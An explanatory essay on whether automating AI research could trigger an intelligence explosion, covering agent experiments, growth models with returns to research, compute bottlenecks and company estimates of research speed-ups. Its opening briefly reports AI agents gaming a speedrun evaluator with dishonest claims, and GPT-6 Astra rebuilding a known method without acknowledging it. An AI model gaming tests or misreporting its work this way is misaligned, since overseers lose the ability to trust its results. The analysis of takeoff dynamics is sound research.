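Prime Intellect had made this trick much harder. It required eight runs with fixed random starting points for a record, and their average had to beat the target by a margin. A stricter evaluator can therefore prevent some of the dishonesty, though Owen and Bye still had to check every claim by hand.

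The newer models GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out before Epoch AI had finished its experiment. They had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, so their results could no longer show whether they would have invented the method. Astra got the highest score of any model by partly rebuilding SDPO without mentioning it. It also searched the code it was given for the name. Fable 5.1 began to build SDPO but gave up after several bad results. In a separate experiment, Epoch AI gave Fable 5 the text of the paper. None of these attempts matched the original result, so the models also had trouble carrying out a known idea.

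Fable 5 is the most instructive case because it came first in Prime Intellect's speedrun. Its best run there lasted 8.7 days on eight processors, or at most 1,670 hours of processor time. It had almost twice as much in Epoch AI's test but failed to improve on the baseline. The two tasks differ in many ways, but the most likely explanation is that a long series of small, known improvements could win the speedrun, while Epoch AI's test required one good new idea. That test covered only one method, with only two models that could not have known the answer.

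Agents can be useful in post-training without inventing anything. The Decoder reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained a smaller model, Luna, from a rather vague prompt. OpenAI said this saved its researchers several weeks, although Kirgis and colleagues point out that the 81 pages of safety documentation for the models don't mention it. Luna was itself the product, so OpenAI didn't have to transfer results from an experiment to a product.

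### ASI-Arch

*AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery*, a July 2025 paper by Yixiu Liu, Pengfei Liu and others, describes ASI-Arch, a system that searches for new model architectures. The paper presents it as the first demonstration of "artificial superintelligence for AI research". One language-model agent proposed designs and wrote the code, another trained and debugged the networks, and a third analysed the results for the next round. The system ran 1,773 experiments, using 20,000 hours of graphics-processor time, and found 106 designs that the paper calls state of the art.

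All the designs were forms of linear attention. A standard language model compares each word with every earlier word, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples that part of the work. Linear attention instead keeps a running summary of fixed size, so the work only doubles. The summary loses some information, and the designs differ in what they keep.

Researchers who discussed the paper online objected to its grand title and to the small scale of its experiments. The system searched for designs using models of about 20 million parameters and confirmed its results on models of about 340 million. The best designs beat human designs of the same type by small margins, which were exaggerated by selecting the top performers from so many candidates. Part of the score that guided the search was a language model's rating of each design, which may have rewarded designs that merely looked inventive.

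The paper also reported a "scaling law for scientific discovery", because the number of successful designs rose steadily with the computing used. But any search with a constant success rate, which here was 6% (106 successes in 1,773 attempts), would produce the same steady rise. The rise would have to accelerate to show that the system was getting better at research.

Liu and the other researchers published their code and designs, so anyone can test the designs on larger models, but no results from such tests are widely known. Gated DeltaNet, one of the human designs that ASI-Arch was meant to beat, has worked in a larger model. Alibaba used it in Qwen3-Next, an 80-billion-parameter model released in September 2025. ASI-Arch showed that an agent can propose, build and test hundreds of working networks without help, but there is no good evidence that any of them would improve a leading model.

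### What a test on a large model costs

Testing on larger models is the obvious remedy, but the compute required rises steeply with model size. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6 × N × D calculations. A common rule of thumb is to train on about 20 tokens per parameter, which brings the total to about 120 × N². A model ten times as large therefore takes a hundred times as much compute to train.

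The next table assumes a processor that does 4 × 10^14 calculations a second, a realistic rate for an H100. The last column gives the number of complete training runs that would fit into 3,000 processor-hours, the budget in Epoch AI's test:

| Parameters | Processor-hours per run | Runs in 3,000 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 0.8 | 3,600 |
| 1 billion | 83 | 36 |
| 10 billion | 8,300 | less than one |
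| 100 billion | 830,000 | less than one |

An agent that tries an idea every four minutes is of little use at the sizes that matter most, where a single test can occupy thousands of processors for days.

Small tests can also reject good ideas. In a 2025 analysis cited by METR, Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that the biggest gains in efficiency came from innovations that help more as models grow, such as the transformer. A search like ASI-Arch's would reject an architecture that is 5% worse at 20 million parameters, even if it were 30% better at 100 billion. Developers therefore often train the same design at several small sizes and extrapolate from the trend. An agent could do this too, but it would have to use most of its compute on the largest models in the series, so it could test far fewer ideas.

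## When automated research would make progress accelerate

If AI agents took over a company's research, progress could jump to a faster pace and stay there. It could also keep accelerating, with each improvement making the next come sooner, as Good's intelligence explosion requires. Whether progress accelerates depends on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and on how far extra researchers can make up for a shortage of compute.

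### A jump in speed

Suppose software efficiency doubles every six months, so it rises fourfold in a year. A company then puts so many automated researchers to work that efficiency doubles every two months, a 64-fold rise in a year. If it still doubles every two months the following year, progress is very fast but isn't accelerating.

The jump could be large because a company can run many copies of a model at once. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate how many human researchers OpenAI's compute could match. The company can generate about 10^13 tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, roughly a researcher's working day. Dividing 10^13 by 500,000 gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, though the estimate could be off by a factor of ten in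 either direction.

This assumes that the models match human experts and cost no more to run than today's. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers a less favourable case, in which the first such systems need thousands of seconds to do what an expert does in one. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, but better software would soon shorten that time. Forethought roughly guesses that full automation would cut the doubling time from about six months to one or two.

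### Three feedback loops

After the jump, research can speed up further only if the AI workforce keeps growing or getting better. AI could do this by improving its own software (the software loop), improving chip design and manufacturing technology (the chip technology loop), or using robots to build more chips and chip factories (the chip production loop).

Forethought gives rough figures for each loop. In the table, effective compute is the amount of calculation multiplied by how efficiently the software uses it. The odds don't account for regulation or other human decisions that might slow progress.

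| Loop | Main delay | Possible increase in effective compute | Odds that the loop alone accelerates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months, to train a new model | 10^12-fold | 50% |
| Chip technology | Many months, to adapt factories and print chips | 10^6-fold | 65% |
| Chip production | Years, to build factories | 10^5-fold | 80% |

Forethought expects AI to automate the software loop first, then chip technology, and then chip production. Software research is entirely digital, and AI companies have records of their own work to train on. Chip technology would take longer because many experiments are physical and much of the knowledge is held outside the AI companies, where specialists pass it on to apprentices. Chip production also needs advanced robots, and AI has made slow progress in robotics.

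The physical limits are very uncertain. For software, Forethought assumes that an AI as good as top human experts will at first take about 10^29 calculations to train, and that a person learns with the equivalent of about 10^24. Matching the efficiency of human learning would therefore bring a 10^5-fold gain. The remaining factor of 10^7 is an estimate of how far software could surpass the brain's efficiency, and nobody has much evidence about that.

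The limit for chips has a firmer basis. Landauer's limit is the minimum energy a computer must use to erase one bit of information. Forethought estimates that chips could become about 100 times better with current technology and 10^6 times better as they approach that limit. Computers that avoid erasing information might go further. Energy limits chip production. Forethought thinks that energy captured on Earth would allow a 10^5-fold increase, and that capturing all the Sun's output would add another factor of 10^9.

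### A model of growth

The software loop has attracted the most analysis, because it has the shortest delay and needs no new hardware. Economists usually model it with a formula for technological progress that Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A be the level of software, so that a company with twice the A needs half the compute for the same AI performance, and let R be research effort. Then

growth rate of A = k × R^λ × A^(−β)

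where k is a constant. The exponent λ allows for duplicated work. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the pace, but if λ is 0.5, the pace rises only 1.41-fold because many of them do the same things. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 1, the same research effort produces half the growth rate once software is twice as good.

While people do the research, R depends on how many of them companies hire. Once AI does all of it on a fixed amount of compute, twice the software efficiency lets the company run twice as many AI researchers, so R rises in proportion to A. Putting A in place of R gives

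growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

Growth therefore accelerates if λ is greater than β, or equivalently if r = λ/β is greater than 1. Researchers call r the returns to research, which is roughly the number of times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles.

In this model, each doubling of A takes 2^(β − λ) times as long as the one before. Suppose that λ is 1, so β is 1/r, and that the first doubling takes six months. At r = 1.2, each doubling takes 0.89 times as long as the last, so the second takes 5.3 months and the third 4.8. Infinitely many doublings would then take a total of 6/(1 − 0.891), or about 55 months. At r = 0.8, each doubling takes 1.19 times as long as the last, so progress gradually slows.

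| r | Length of each doubling relative to the last | Time for 5 doublings | Time for 10 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 186 months | 511 years |
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 44 months | 148 months |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 30 months | 60 months |
| 1.2 | 0.89 | 24 months | 38 months |
| 2.0 | 0.71 | 17 months | 20 months |

A small difference in r has little effect at first but a large effect later. After two years, software would be 32 times as efficient if r = 1.2 and about 10 times as efficient if r = 0.8, though even the smaller gain would be remarkable.

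Real software cannot improve without limit in 55 months, so the model must fail before then. Forethought's limit of 10^12 is about 40 doublings, and at r = 1.2 the fortieth would take two days. Training time would become a constraint much earlier. After six doublings, a little over two years in, the next would take three months, as long as it now takes to train a leading AI model. r must also fall below 1 as software nears its limit, and would be zero at the limit.

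### Ideas get harder to find

In most fields, research has to grow just to keep progress steady. The economists Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb found in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that doubling chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s.

Although ideas for better chips became much harder to find, r was still well above 1. Research effort rose 18-fold, or about 4.2 doublings. Over roughly the same four decades, chip density doubled about every two years, or 20 times, so r, the number of density doublings per doubling of effort, was nearly 5. Chips did not improve explosively, because better chips did not produce more chip researchers in the same proportion.

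For software, Forethought relies mainly on estimates by Epoch AI. These compare the growth in efficiency in a field with the growth in research on it:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning (learning by trial and error) | 1.6 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |

The image recognition figure is probably the most relevant, because modern AI also uses neural networks, but its 90% range is 0.8 to 2.4. Forethought also makes a cruder estimate for algorithms in general. The typical algorithm for large problems became about 28% more efficient each year, while the number of American programmers and computer science graduates grew by about 7%, which gives an r of 4.

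Forethought then uses judgement to adjust these figures. Most of the data measure only how efficiently a company can train a model, not better ways of using it or abilities that earlier models lacked. Each of these might raise r by up to a factor of two, so Forethought's best guess rises to between 1 and 4. It then lowers this to between 0.5 and 2, because in the past researchers had more compute every year. In the table above, a 32-fold improvement takes from 17 months to more than 15 years across that range.

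In *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, Davidson and Houlden use a central estimate of 1.2, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They estimate about a 60% chance that a software explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, but only about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one.

### Better data, but not much better

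*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives new estimates of r for computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers to measure research effort. The central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, with language models the highest. The 90% range lies entirely above 1 only for language models, where it starts at 1.07.

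Chan and colleagues use these results to show how fast progress might become. Averaged over the three fields, λ is 1.40 and β is 1.01, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, progress is ten times as fast after about 17 months. A year of progress at the current rate would then take five weeks.

The λ in that calculation is surprisingly high. It means that twice as many researchers make progress 2.6 times as fast, whereas duplicated work should make it less than twice as fast. This suggests that the estimates partly reflect something other than research effort. If λ were 1 and r stayed the same, the tenfold speed-up would take about 23 months instead of 17, which is not a huge difference.

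One candidate is ideas from outside the field. Ho and Whitfill point out that language models use "residual connections", shortcuts between layers of a network, which owe much to work on computer vision. Counting only language papers leaves out that work. Another candidate is compute. If software improved partly because researchers had more machines to experiment on, the formula attributes to the researchers gains that the machines made possible, and r comes out too high for a company with fixed compute.

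Ho and Whitfill also tried to measure effort directly, from OpenAI's staff and computing budget after 2022. Per year, in logarithmic units, they put the growth of software efficiency at 1.1, of compute at 1.3 and of staff at 0.85. They gave compute about two-thirds of the weight because that is roughly its share of research spending. This implies

r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

When the same researchers measured effort differently, their result fell just below the threshold. This method is also incomplete because it ignores everything OpenAI learned from academics and competitors.

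The deeper problem is that economists developed the formula for economies that grow by a few per cent a year, whereas an intelligence explosion would increase research effort by orders of magnitude within a few years. With unlimited researchers, the formula predicts immediate, unlimited progress. Ho and Whitfill object that nobody could make infinite progress in five minutes, however many brilliant researchers they employed, because experiments take time and some discoveries depend on earlier ones.

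### The compute objection

The calculation so far assumes that more AI researchers can always make research faster, even with the same machines. But most AI research is experimental, and a million more researchers would have to compete for time on the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went into the final training of its products and the rest went into experiments.

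Economists describe how well one input can replace another with a constant elasticity of substitution (CES) function. If compute C and AI labour L have equal weights, and both equal 1 today, then

research speed = (½ × C^ρ + ½ × L^ρ)^(1/ρ)

If ρ is negative, compute (C) and labour (L) are complements, so research needs some of each. As L grows without limit while C stays at 1, the term L^ρ approaches zero and the speed cannot exceed (½)^(1/ρ). At ρ = −1, the maximum is 2, and the formula is Amdahl's law for a project that spends half its time waiting for machines.

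The formula gives these results for fixed compute:

| ρ | Speed-up with 1,000 times as much labour | Speed-up with unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|
| −1 | 2 | 2 |
| −0.4 | 5 | 6 |
| −0.2 | 10 | 32 |
| −0.1 | 18 | 1,024 |
| 0 | 32 | No limit |

If ρ is below zero, the software loop can accelerate only for a while, even when ideas are easy to find. Extra labour eventually adds almost nothing, and progress then slows because ideas keep getting harder to find.

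Epoch AI made this argument in a post that Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) quotes. As an example, the post used an estimate of how easily machines replace workers in American manufacturing, which corresponds to a ρ of −0.4. At that value, research could become at most about six times as fast. Epoch AI acknowledged that it knew of no good estimate for AI research itself.

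Ho and Whitfill reach a pessimistic result even at ρ = 0, where labour has no hard ceiling. If compute has two-thirds of the weight in research, doubling labour alone has a third of the effect on r. Dividing their estimates by three puts them all below 1, including the one for language models.

Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Mechanize, a start-up trying to automate software engineering, agrees that labour is not enough. In Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, he says that automating research would be useful but would not by itself "drive this enormous capabilities progress".

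The software engineer Steve Newman combined the shortage of compute with the growing difficulty of finding ideas in *The AI Explosion Might Never Happen*, written in the days of GPT-4. He imagines a company that makes $10 million worth of widgets a year and spends $5 million developing a process that is 3% more efficient. The process saves $300,000 a year, so the research takes more than 16 years to pay for itself. This feedback loop is far too weak to finance ever faster growth. Newman adds that people teach the next generation of teachers, and chips run the software that designs better chips, but neither process has run out of control.

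These examples show that not every feedback loop explodes, but they are little evidence of how strong this one is. Software that needs half the compute lets a company run twice as many AI researchers, whereas better teaching does not double the number of teachers. Newman considered a workforce a hundred times larger than today's, which he thought might double the pace of progress for several years, or only sustain the existing pace for longer as ideas became harder to find.

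### Davidson's reply

In Forethought's analysis, Tom Davidson calls limited compute the strongest objection to a software explosion, but he doubts that figures from factories apply to AI research. Economists have typically measured ρ when the ratio of labour to machines changed about twofold, whereas an intelligence explosion would change it by many orders of magnitude. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be closer to zero, perhaps because companies learn to organise production around whatever they have plenty of. AI researchers who think quickly might reorganise their work in weeks.

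The factory data also cover only the number of workers, while automated researchers would become more capable. Davidson mentions a survey of eight AI researchers, whose median guess was that progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the best one at their company.

One argument for acceleration is that research needs experiments rather than compute itself. If software becomes twice as efficient, a company can run twice as many experiments on models of a given ability with the same compute. Sceptics reply that experiments have to grow with the best models, which also get larger as software improves. On this view, an experiment that used 1% of a company's compute before the improvement would still use 1% after it, so the company could run no more experiments than before.

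Davidson answers that the world has enough AI compute for fewer such large experiments than it did ten years ago, because the largest training runs have grown faster than the total supply of compute. Yet software progress did not slow down. This is good evidence against the strictest version of the objection, but weaker evidence about fixed compute, because researchers had many more chips every year and could run more small and medium-sized experiments.

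Finally, Davidson finds the low ceilings implausible. At ρ = −0.4, trillions of superintelligent researchers could not speed up progress even tenfold, although they could remove every bug before a test, stop unpromising experiments early and rely more on small models. He therefore considers a ρ between −0.2 and 0 most likely. This argument rests on intuition about what such researchers could do, and a sceptic can accept the low ceiling instead.

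With 1,000 times as much labour, research is 10 times as fast at ρ = −0.2 and 32 times as fast at ρ = 0. That difference is larger than Davidson suggests when he writes that values within that range make little difference early in an explosion. His overall estimate is still cautious. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise 100,000-fold in under a year without new hardware. At the recent rate, a rise that large would take about four years.

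### Evidence from AI companies

Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to measure how easily labour can replace compute in AI research. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses data from 2014 to 2024 on how four leading AI companies responded as compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If compute and researchers were complements, the companies should have spent a growing share of their budgets on researchers, to avoid a shortage of them. They did not, which suggests that labour and compute can replace each other fairly easily.

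Whitfill and Wu got the opposite answer when they counted experiments close in size to the leading models instead of raw compute. Those experiments became more expensive, and the companies spent a growing share of their budgets on compute, as they would if large experiments were a bottleneck. So the evidence on ρ depends on whether researchers can learn what they need from small models, which is also the question that divides Davidson from his critics.

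The tests of agents on small models do not settle this either. Muon, for example, carried over from the NanoGPT speedrun to much larger models, but apparently with a smaller advantage. Cunningham and colleagues report that software progress seems to have been faster in training leading models, at about 2.5-fold a year, than in training small ones, at 1.5-fold. If the best new methods work only with more compute, software progress would eventually stop on fixed compute. But researchers may have found those methods because they expected to have more compute, and might otherwise have looked for different ones.

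A company could find out more by giving randomly chosen teams different amounts of compute and labour and comparing their progress. Cunningham and colleagues suggest the cheaper method of asking research managers how much more they would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both.

### Partial automation and growth spurts

The growth model describes a company that has automated all its research. Cunningham and colleagues also work out the conditions under which progress would accelerate before research is fully automated. They multiply three numbers: the returns to research, the effect of more capable AI on research effort, and the effect of more efficient software on AI capability. If the product is greater than 1, progress accelerates without more people or compute.

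Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because software efficiency and research inputs have both roughly tripled each year. They measure capability with Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks. One point on the index is about the difference between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8, and progress would accelerate if each extra point made research at least 15% more productive. Engineers' reports imply about 9%, which is probably an overestimate. The software loop was therefore too weak to accelerate, although they think it is getting stronger.

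Acceleration might also be brief. Suppose training a model consists of two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times as efficient reduces the total compute by just under half, and further improvements to it would save almost nothing. Cunningham and colleagues call these brief accelerations growth spurts. They are most likely in work that a program can score, such as optimising kernels. A kernel that already uses half of a chip's capacity can become at most twice as fast.

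Tasks that only people can do would have a similar effect. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) separates software that makes AI cheaper to run from software that lets it do more kinds of research task. In its model, every kind of task is necessary to some extent, so running more copies of the same AI leaves the human tasks as a bottleneck. If AI remains poor at choosing research questions, for example, people would still have to choose them. Ho and Whitfill say that even an infinite number of copies of GPT-2 would probably have little impact on the world.

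Long training runs would also slow the software loop, though companies could shorten them. In Forethought's example, a company that made training 30 times as efficient could train a model ten times as large in a third of the time, cutting a two-month run to 20 days. It could also keep improving an existing model after its main training, which is quicker.

### When compute grows as well

Assuming fixed compute helps isolate the software loop, but it is unrealistic. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows 3.3-fold a year. Part of this growth already comes from a feedback loop in which better models bring in revenue and investment that pay for more chips.

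A company can make much faster progress than today even with an r below 1, as long as compute keeps growing. If the number of AI researchers depends on both software and chips, and λ is again 1, software growth in the model settles at r/(1 − r) times the growth rate of compute. At r = 0.5, software and compute grow equally fast. At r = 0.8, software grows four times as fast, which would mean a doubling in less than two months if compute kept growing 3.3-fold a year. This estimate is optimistic because it ignores any shortage of compute for experiments.

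AI could strengthen that growth through the chip loops. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) estimates that r for chip technology is perhaps 4, given that the easiest improvements have already been made. It lowers the figure further because experts think current chip technology is approaching fundamental limits, but still estimates that r is comfortably above 1. For chip production, r should be about 1 even without new ideas, because twice as many robots can build twice as many robots and factories. Better robots would raise r, and scarce raw materials would lower it.

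The values of r for different loops add up, so a weak software loop could still contribute to an explosion. If r were 0.8 for software and 2 for chip technology, the total would be 2.8, and neither a small error in the software estimate nor a modest bottleneck would bring it below 1. Forethought puts the odds of acceleration at 75% for these two loops together and 90% for all three. Those odds don't cover how soon progress would accelerate. Chips and factories are slow to build, so an explosion that depended on chips could begin at about the pace of the early 2020s and take much longer to become fast.

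## How much AI has sped up research so far, and the forecasts

The growth model assumes that AI does all of the research. No company had announced this by December 2026, but several had estimated how much AI was already speeding up their work. The estimates range from no significant speed-up at Google DeepMind to about twelvefold in informal reports from Anthropic's staff. They differ partly because people use "speed-up" for four things: tasks completed, hours saved, research output and the rate of progress.

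Suppose a researcher asks an agent to do an analysis that would have taken her three hours, and the agent completes the task exactly as she asked. She spent an hour writing the instructions and checking the result, so she saved two hours. She uses them to set up an extra experiment, which adds to her research output. But the experiment waits two weeks for free processors and then finds nothing useful, so the company's next model is no better than it would have been, and the rate of progress doesn't change.

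### Tasks completed

The most detailed figures on tasks are in OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a report from November. It estimates how often agents finish the work that researchers give them without any human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) lists the results by how long a person would need:

| Time a person would need | Completed unaided, March | Completed unaided, October |
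|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

Success also depended on the kind of work. Between August and mid-October, agents succeeded in 79% of jobs that involved monitoring training runs for problems, but only 25% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models for users.

OpenAI cautions that researchers may have changed what they delegate, and this alone could change the average a lot. If agents did only these two kinds of job and monitoring made up 20% of the jobs, the overall success rate would be 36%. If researchers then noticed that agents are good at monitoring and raised its share to 50%, the rate would rise to 52% with no improvement in the model.

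Researchers still help with many of the longer tasks. In an earlier report under the same title, published in September, OpenAI found that people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks of the previous six months. OpenAI nevertheless announced in that report that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. This definition allows for human direction and sets no success rate, so a system could meet it even if people often intervened and it failed most of the time.

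### METR's time horizons

METR measures ability on its own tasks rather than on a company's daily work. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced its best-known measure, the 50% time horizon. METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long they take people rather than how long the model runs.

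The horizon was about an hour in March 2025. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks, and estimated that it doubles about every 3.6 months. A working month is about 167 hours. If the trend continues, the horizon will reach that length in

3.6 × log₂(167/27) = 3.6 × 2.63 ≈ 9.5 months

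or in early September 2027. The result depends heavily on the doubling time. From 2019 to 2025 the horizon doubled a little less than twice a year, and at one doubling every seven months a working month would be about 18 months away.

The horizon lengths are less certain than the trend. In the original analysis, METR treated the average time of the people who succeeded at a task as its exact difficulty, though often only a few had tried it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) varied this assumption and found that the doubling time changed by less than 10%, while the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error that large would put the November figure between 12 and 62 hours and move the date for reaching a working month by about four months.

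A 50% success rate also leaves out reliability. If a project consists of ten tasks in a row, and the agent has an independent 50% chance of success on each, it completes the whole project about once in a thousand attempts. At 80% per task it succeeds 11% of the time, and at 99%, 90% of the time. Retrying failed tasks can make up for some of this if a good evaluator can identify a correct result. Five independent attempts at a task with a 50% success rate give a 97% chance of at least one success. Without an evaluator, someone has to work out which of the five results is right. The 97% figure also assumes that the agent has a 50% chance on every task, and retrying doesn't help if it instead always solves half of the tasks and never solves the rest.

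OpenAI's own records imply much shorter horizons than METR's tests. Its agents completed 46% of the two-to-four-hour tasks, so their success rate probably falls to 50% at around two or three hours, about a tenth of METR's figure. The gap is wider at a success rate of 80%. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares records from OpenAI and Google with horizons extrapolated from METR's data. Its ratios imply that agents reach an 80% success rate only on tasks of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and about 9 minutes at Google.

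Naam concludes that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what AI can do in practice. Real work is messier than a test that a program can mark, but an 80% threshold is harsh for real work because some of the tasks people delegate may be impossible. If a quarter of them rest on an idea that cannot work or on data that nobody has, even a perfect agent would succeed only 75% of the time, and its 80% horizon would be zero. Naam discusses this objection himself, but it doesn't explain the tenfold gap at 50% nearly as well, so I would not expect an agent with a 27-hour horizon to take over a researcher's three-day assignments.

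METR's November update also included tasks that require judgement, and models did worse on these. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, but they usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested on its coding and optimisation tasks.

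### Hours saved

The broadest figures on time saved come from scientists outside the AI companies' own research teams. *AI in Science* (Codreanu et al., 2026), a study by Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and Britain. On average, they said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week, and nearly half used it every day.

If a scientist works 45 hours a week, and AI saves seven of them, the old week's work now takes 38 hours. The speed-up is

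45 / (45 − 7) ≈ 1.18

or at most about 1.2. To achieve even that, the scientist has to spend every saved hour on equally useful research, and none of it waiting for equipment or results. The calculation does leave out research that nobody would have attempted without AI, which saves no hours because it used to take none.

Many of the scientists already lacked the capacity to test all their hypotheses. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. Scientists who use the time they save to think of more hypotheses add to this backlog. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later ones, such as testing and checking.

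People are also poor judges of how much time AI saves them. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer when allowed to use AI tools, but believed the tools had made them 20% faster. Today's tools are much better, but the trial is still a reason to doubt self-reports. Anthropic used a staff survey in an assessment of the risks from its models, but METR (2026) judged the survey to be weak evidence, partly because of its sample size and how the company had framed the questions.

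### Research output

The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that agents now do 5.7 eight-hour days of work per day for each OpenAI researcher, an elevenfold increase. The median researcher uses $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and the heaviest tenth each use at least $23,000 worth.

These figures measure what goes into research; the results are harder to count. Grendel1209 (2026), in *Grendel1209's Shortform*, a series of posts on the discussion site LessWrong, points out that OpenAI's charts show roughly eight times as much code per contributor but almost no recent growth in experiments per researcher. Experiments need processors, so their number may depend more on OpenAI's supply of compute than on its agents.

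It is also hard to tell from the increase in code how much research has sped up. Thomas Kwa of METR has modelled a case where every project needs code and other work in fixed proportions. If researchers used to spend half their time on code, and AI made coding instantaneous, they could complete twice as many projects and so would write twice as much code. An eightfold increase means something else has changed. AI may be speeding up the other work too, or researchers may be writing code for ideas they would once have thought too unpromising to test.

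In OpenAI's report, the median of 101 respondents said they would give up 40% of their team's staff to keep the best coding agents for three months. As a rough estimate, if the remaining 60% can do as much with agents as the whole team could without them, each person does about 1.7 times as much work (1/0.6). That is far below the twelvefold gain that Anthropic's employees report. The estimate may be too low, because respondents may have assumed they could fall back on weaker agents and may have been reluctant to give up colleagues.

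Agents may have begun to contribute ideas as well as labour. The researchers OpenAI interviewed said that people had come up with the GPT-6 Astra ideas they discussed, but that Codex had helped generate key insights for training the model's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra. They also complained of poor research judgement and "AI slop". The two models that failed Epoch AI's test of invention were older than both Astra models.

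### The rate of progress at Anthropic

OpenAI expects overall progress to grow more slowly than its figures for code and agent use, because the tasks that are hardest to automate will take up more of researchers' time. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) measures progress itself, using internal records and Anthropic's own version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, Anthropic's models had improved on this index 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR thinks AI probably accounts for most of the acceleration.

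Outsiders can't check the most important part of that conclusion because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR adds that much of this evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. The index also consists largely of tasks with checkable answers. Epoch AI found a similar acceleration in three public measures, but notes that these measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, and that other abilities may not have improved as quickly.

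The same data may fit a less dramatic explanation. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) suggests that Anthropic's models made a single large jump with the arrival of Mythos, its largest model family, and then improved 1.63 times as fast as before. A jump that comes from building a larger model need not happen again.

If AI has doubled the rate of progress, it must have sped up the researchers by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works this out in three steps:

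1. Progress comes from more compute and from better software. If each used to contribute half, and compute keeps growing as before, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times.
2. Software progress needs both researchers and compute for experiments. If the two matter equally, its speed rises with the square root of the researchers' labour, so the labour has to increase four- to ninefold.
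3. Ideas get harder to find, and faster progress uses up the easy ones sooner. After several months at the higher speed, the necessary increase is perhaps tenfold.

Cotra calls the result very uncertain, but notes that it is close to the twelvefold gain that staff reported. Another of Anthropic's figures fits less well. The Rundown AI reports that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, meaning it completed most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. By Amdahl's law, even if that 26% took no time, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. For a tenfold gain, the other 74% would also have to go more than seven times as fast. Claude assists with much of that work and may have taken on more of it by October, but a sevenfold gain on tasks that people still lead is a large assumption.

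Based on METR's assessment, Tom Davidson of Forethought now expects AI to automate AI research considerably sooner, but he is only moderately more confident that progress would then keep accelerating (*Updates from METR report*, 2026). He argues that a twofold speed-up from extra labour rules out the strictest versions of the compute objection, but that a shortage of compute could still slow research later.

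### Google DeepMind's two statements

Google DeepMind reported in October that it had seen no significant speed-up in its own AI progress. According to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026), AI wrote most of the company's production code, but about 88% of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. The company's internal index of AI capability had risen at a steady rate. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company attributed to more compute and organisational investment.

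In an interview published on 29 November, Google DeepMind's chief Koray Kavukcuoglu called recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps build its successors, a major factor in the lab's recent gains. The News International reported the interview in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026).

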